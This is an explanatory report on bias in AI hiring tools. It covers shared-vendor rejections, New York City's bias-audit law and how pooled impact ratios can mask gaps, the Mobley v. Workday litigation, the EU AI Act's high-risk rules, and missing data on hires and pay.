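Relying on one vendor also made rejections more alike across employers. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none, a higher share than if the decisions had been independent. Bommasani and colleagues estimated that an applicant would need to submit 25 applications to reduce the risk of rejection everywhere to 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. They found no such pattern in data from Kline and colleagues' field experiment, where many employers made their own decisions.

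Language models might create the same problem if many employers used the same model. If it undervalued a woman's résumé at one company, it could do so again at the next, so applying elsewhere would help her less. This could happen even if the gender gap at each employer was small and did not grow.

### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores rather than a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

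An audit may use data that a vendor has collected from several employers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's example calculation appears to pool all of these data, and the official guidance does not address how pooled ratios differ from ratios for single positions.

Pooling results across jobs can hide gaps in opposite directions because they cancel out, as they did across occupations in the Bocconi study. Even if a tool has an adverse impact on women in every job, pooling can hide it when women apply more often for jobs that are easier to get.

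Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a customer service job, where most people pass, and a finance job, where most do not.

| | Women who pass | Men who pass | Women's rate divided by men's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer service | 420 of 700 (60%) | 240 of 300 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Finance | 63 of 300 (21%) | 210 of 700 (30%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 483 of 1,000 (48.3%) | 450 of 1,000 (45.0%) | 1.07 |

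Women pass at lower rates than men for both jobs, with impact ratios below 0.80. They appear to do slightly better than men in the pooled data because 70 percent of them applied for customer service, where the pass rate is much higher. An auditor who saw only the bottom row would report an impact ratio of 1.00 for women and 0.93 for men. A woman who applied for the finance job could not learn her own chances from that report.

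Many positions attract too few applicants for a separate analysis to distinguish a real gap from chance. Grouping similar jobs did not work well as a compromise for pymetrics. When Bommasani and colleagues combined positions into broad occupational groups, the ratios rose above 0.80 again everywhere except for Black and Asian applicants for architecture and engineering jobs. An auditor therefore needs to report results for each position that has enough data, and say how many do not.

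Using the median as the cutoff can also hide disparities, because the same small difference in average scores gives a lower impact ratio when the cutoff is stricter. An employer that interviewed only the highest scorers could fall below the four-fifths guideline even though the audit reported a ratio well above it.

Many employers may also avoid the audits. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide whether theirs do. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that found this discretion had limited the law's effect. An employer can argue that its recruiters make the real decisions, but the experiment on biased recommendations shows that people can follow a tool closely even when the final choice is theirs.

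### The Workday lawsuit

The question of who decides is also central to *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit over software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley sued the software's vendor, Workday, in 2023, alleging that its recommendation system discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs, all over 40, say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview.

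In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* of May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley's age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), his allegation of a single policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" people, was enough at this early stage, where the standard of proof is low. The court did not rule on whether the software discriminates.

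Workday tried to narrow the case in January 2026 by arguing that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, HR Dive reports. In June the judge refused to dismiss claims against the company, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Those claims concerned disability discrimination and California employment law, according to *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026).

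The dispute now also covers gender, as the plaintiffs want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to reject those classes and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age group.

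Workday also argues the applicants' experiences differ too much to be handled in one case. They applied to hundreds of employers over six years, and each employer chose which features to switch on. The case concerns three features, which compare résumés with job postings, measure how well an application fits a vacancy, and find past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two different companies built these features with different data.

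The pymetrics study could help either side of this argument. It shows that a vendor's models can disadvantage the same group at many employers, which supports treating the applicants together. But the disadvantage appeared in only some positions, which supports Workday's claim that no single answer will apply to all applicants. Neither the lawsuit nor the study shows how often a large language model rejects women, and the court has not yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

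### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates hiring software without requiring proof of discrimination. It classifies systems as high-risk if employers use them to target job advertisements, filter applications, evaluate candidates, monitor performance, or decide on promotion, dismissal or the terms of employment. An employer's tool for setting salaries would probably be high-risk too. A general chatbot that advises job applicants on what salary to request probably would not be, even though some of the largest gender gaps in pay experiments came from such advice.

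Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data for possible bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers must assign that oversight to competent staff, monitor how the system performs, and tell applicants that it is being used. The Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

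Bommasani and colleagues say these duties apply from August 2, 2026, the date in the Act as the EU passed it. But in November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027, so employers should check the amended text before relying on the original date.

Requiring human oversight is sensible, but its benefit depends on what the overseer can do. A recruiter who sees one recommendation and has a minute per résumé is in a similar position to the participants who copied biased recommendations. The Danish recruiters, who could search for other candidates, did better. Oversight also comes too late to help anyone who did not apply. In Irlenbusch and colleagues' experiment, 19 percent of non-competitive women applied when GPT-4o gave the final score, whether or not it first saw a person's score.

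### Missing data on hires, pay and promotions

None of these studies follows applicants from a language model's recommendation to a job. Jobindex doesn't know whether the people its recruiters contacted were hired. Bommasani and colleagues know whom the vendor recommended but not whom employers chose, and the other experiments used invented applicants or jobs. Likewise, the studies of salary advice recorded the figure a model suggested, not what anyone asked for or received.

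A shortlist does not reliably predict who will be hired. A manager who interviews three women and three men might undo a gap from the first screen or widen it. Bommasani and colleagues cite one study in which people who used algorithmic recommendations made more discriminatory decisions than people who did not, and others in which following the recommendations led to better or less conventional hires.

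The most informative study would randomly assign similar vacancies to screening with or without a language model. For each vacancy, the employer would record the model's output, the shortlist, the person hired and the salary offered, separately for men and women. If 2 percent of male applicants and 1.8 percent of female applicants were hired, the study would need about 73,000 applicants of each sex to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few employers have that many applicants for comparable jobs, but a vendor or a large job platform might.

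Starting pay is harder to interpret because it is only observed for people who get an offer. If a model advanced only the strongest women, women's average starting pay might rise while fewer women were hired. Researchers would have to compare offers to men and women with similar experience in the same job. They would also have to record how much each candidate asked for, since a chatbot's advice could lower the request before the employer made any decision.

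Promotions take years to observe, and employers may replace their model several times in that period. A study that began in 2026 might therefore produce its first results on promotion after everyone had stopped using the original model. Employers could make such research possible by recording which model and prompt they used for each decision. They could then compare the careers of people assessed by different versions, including those a recruiter hired against the model's recommendation.
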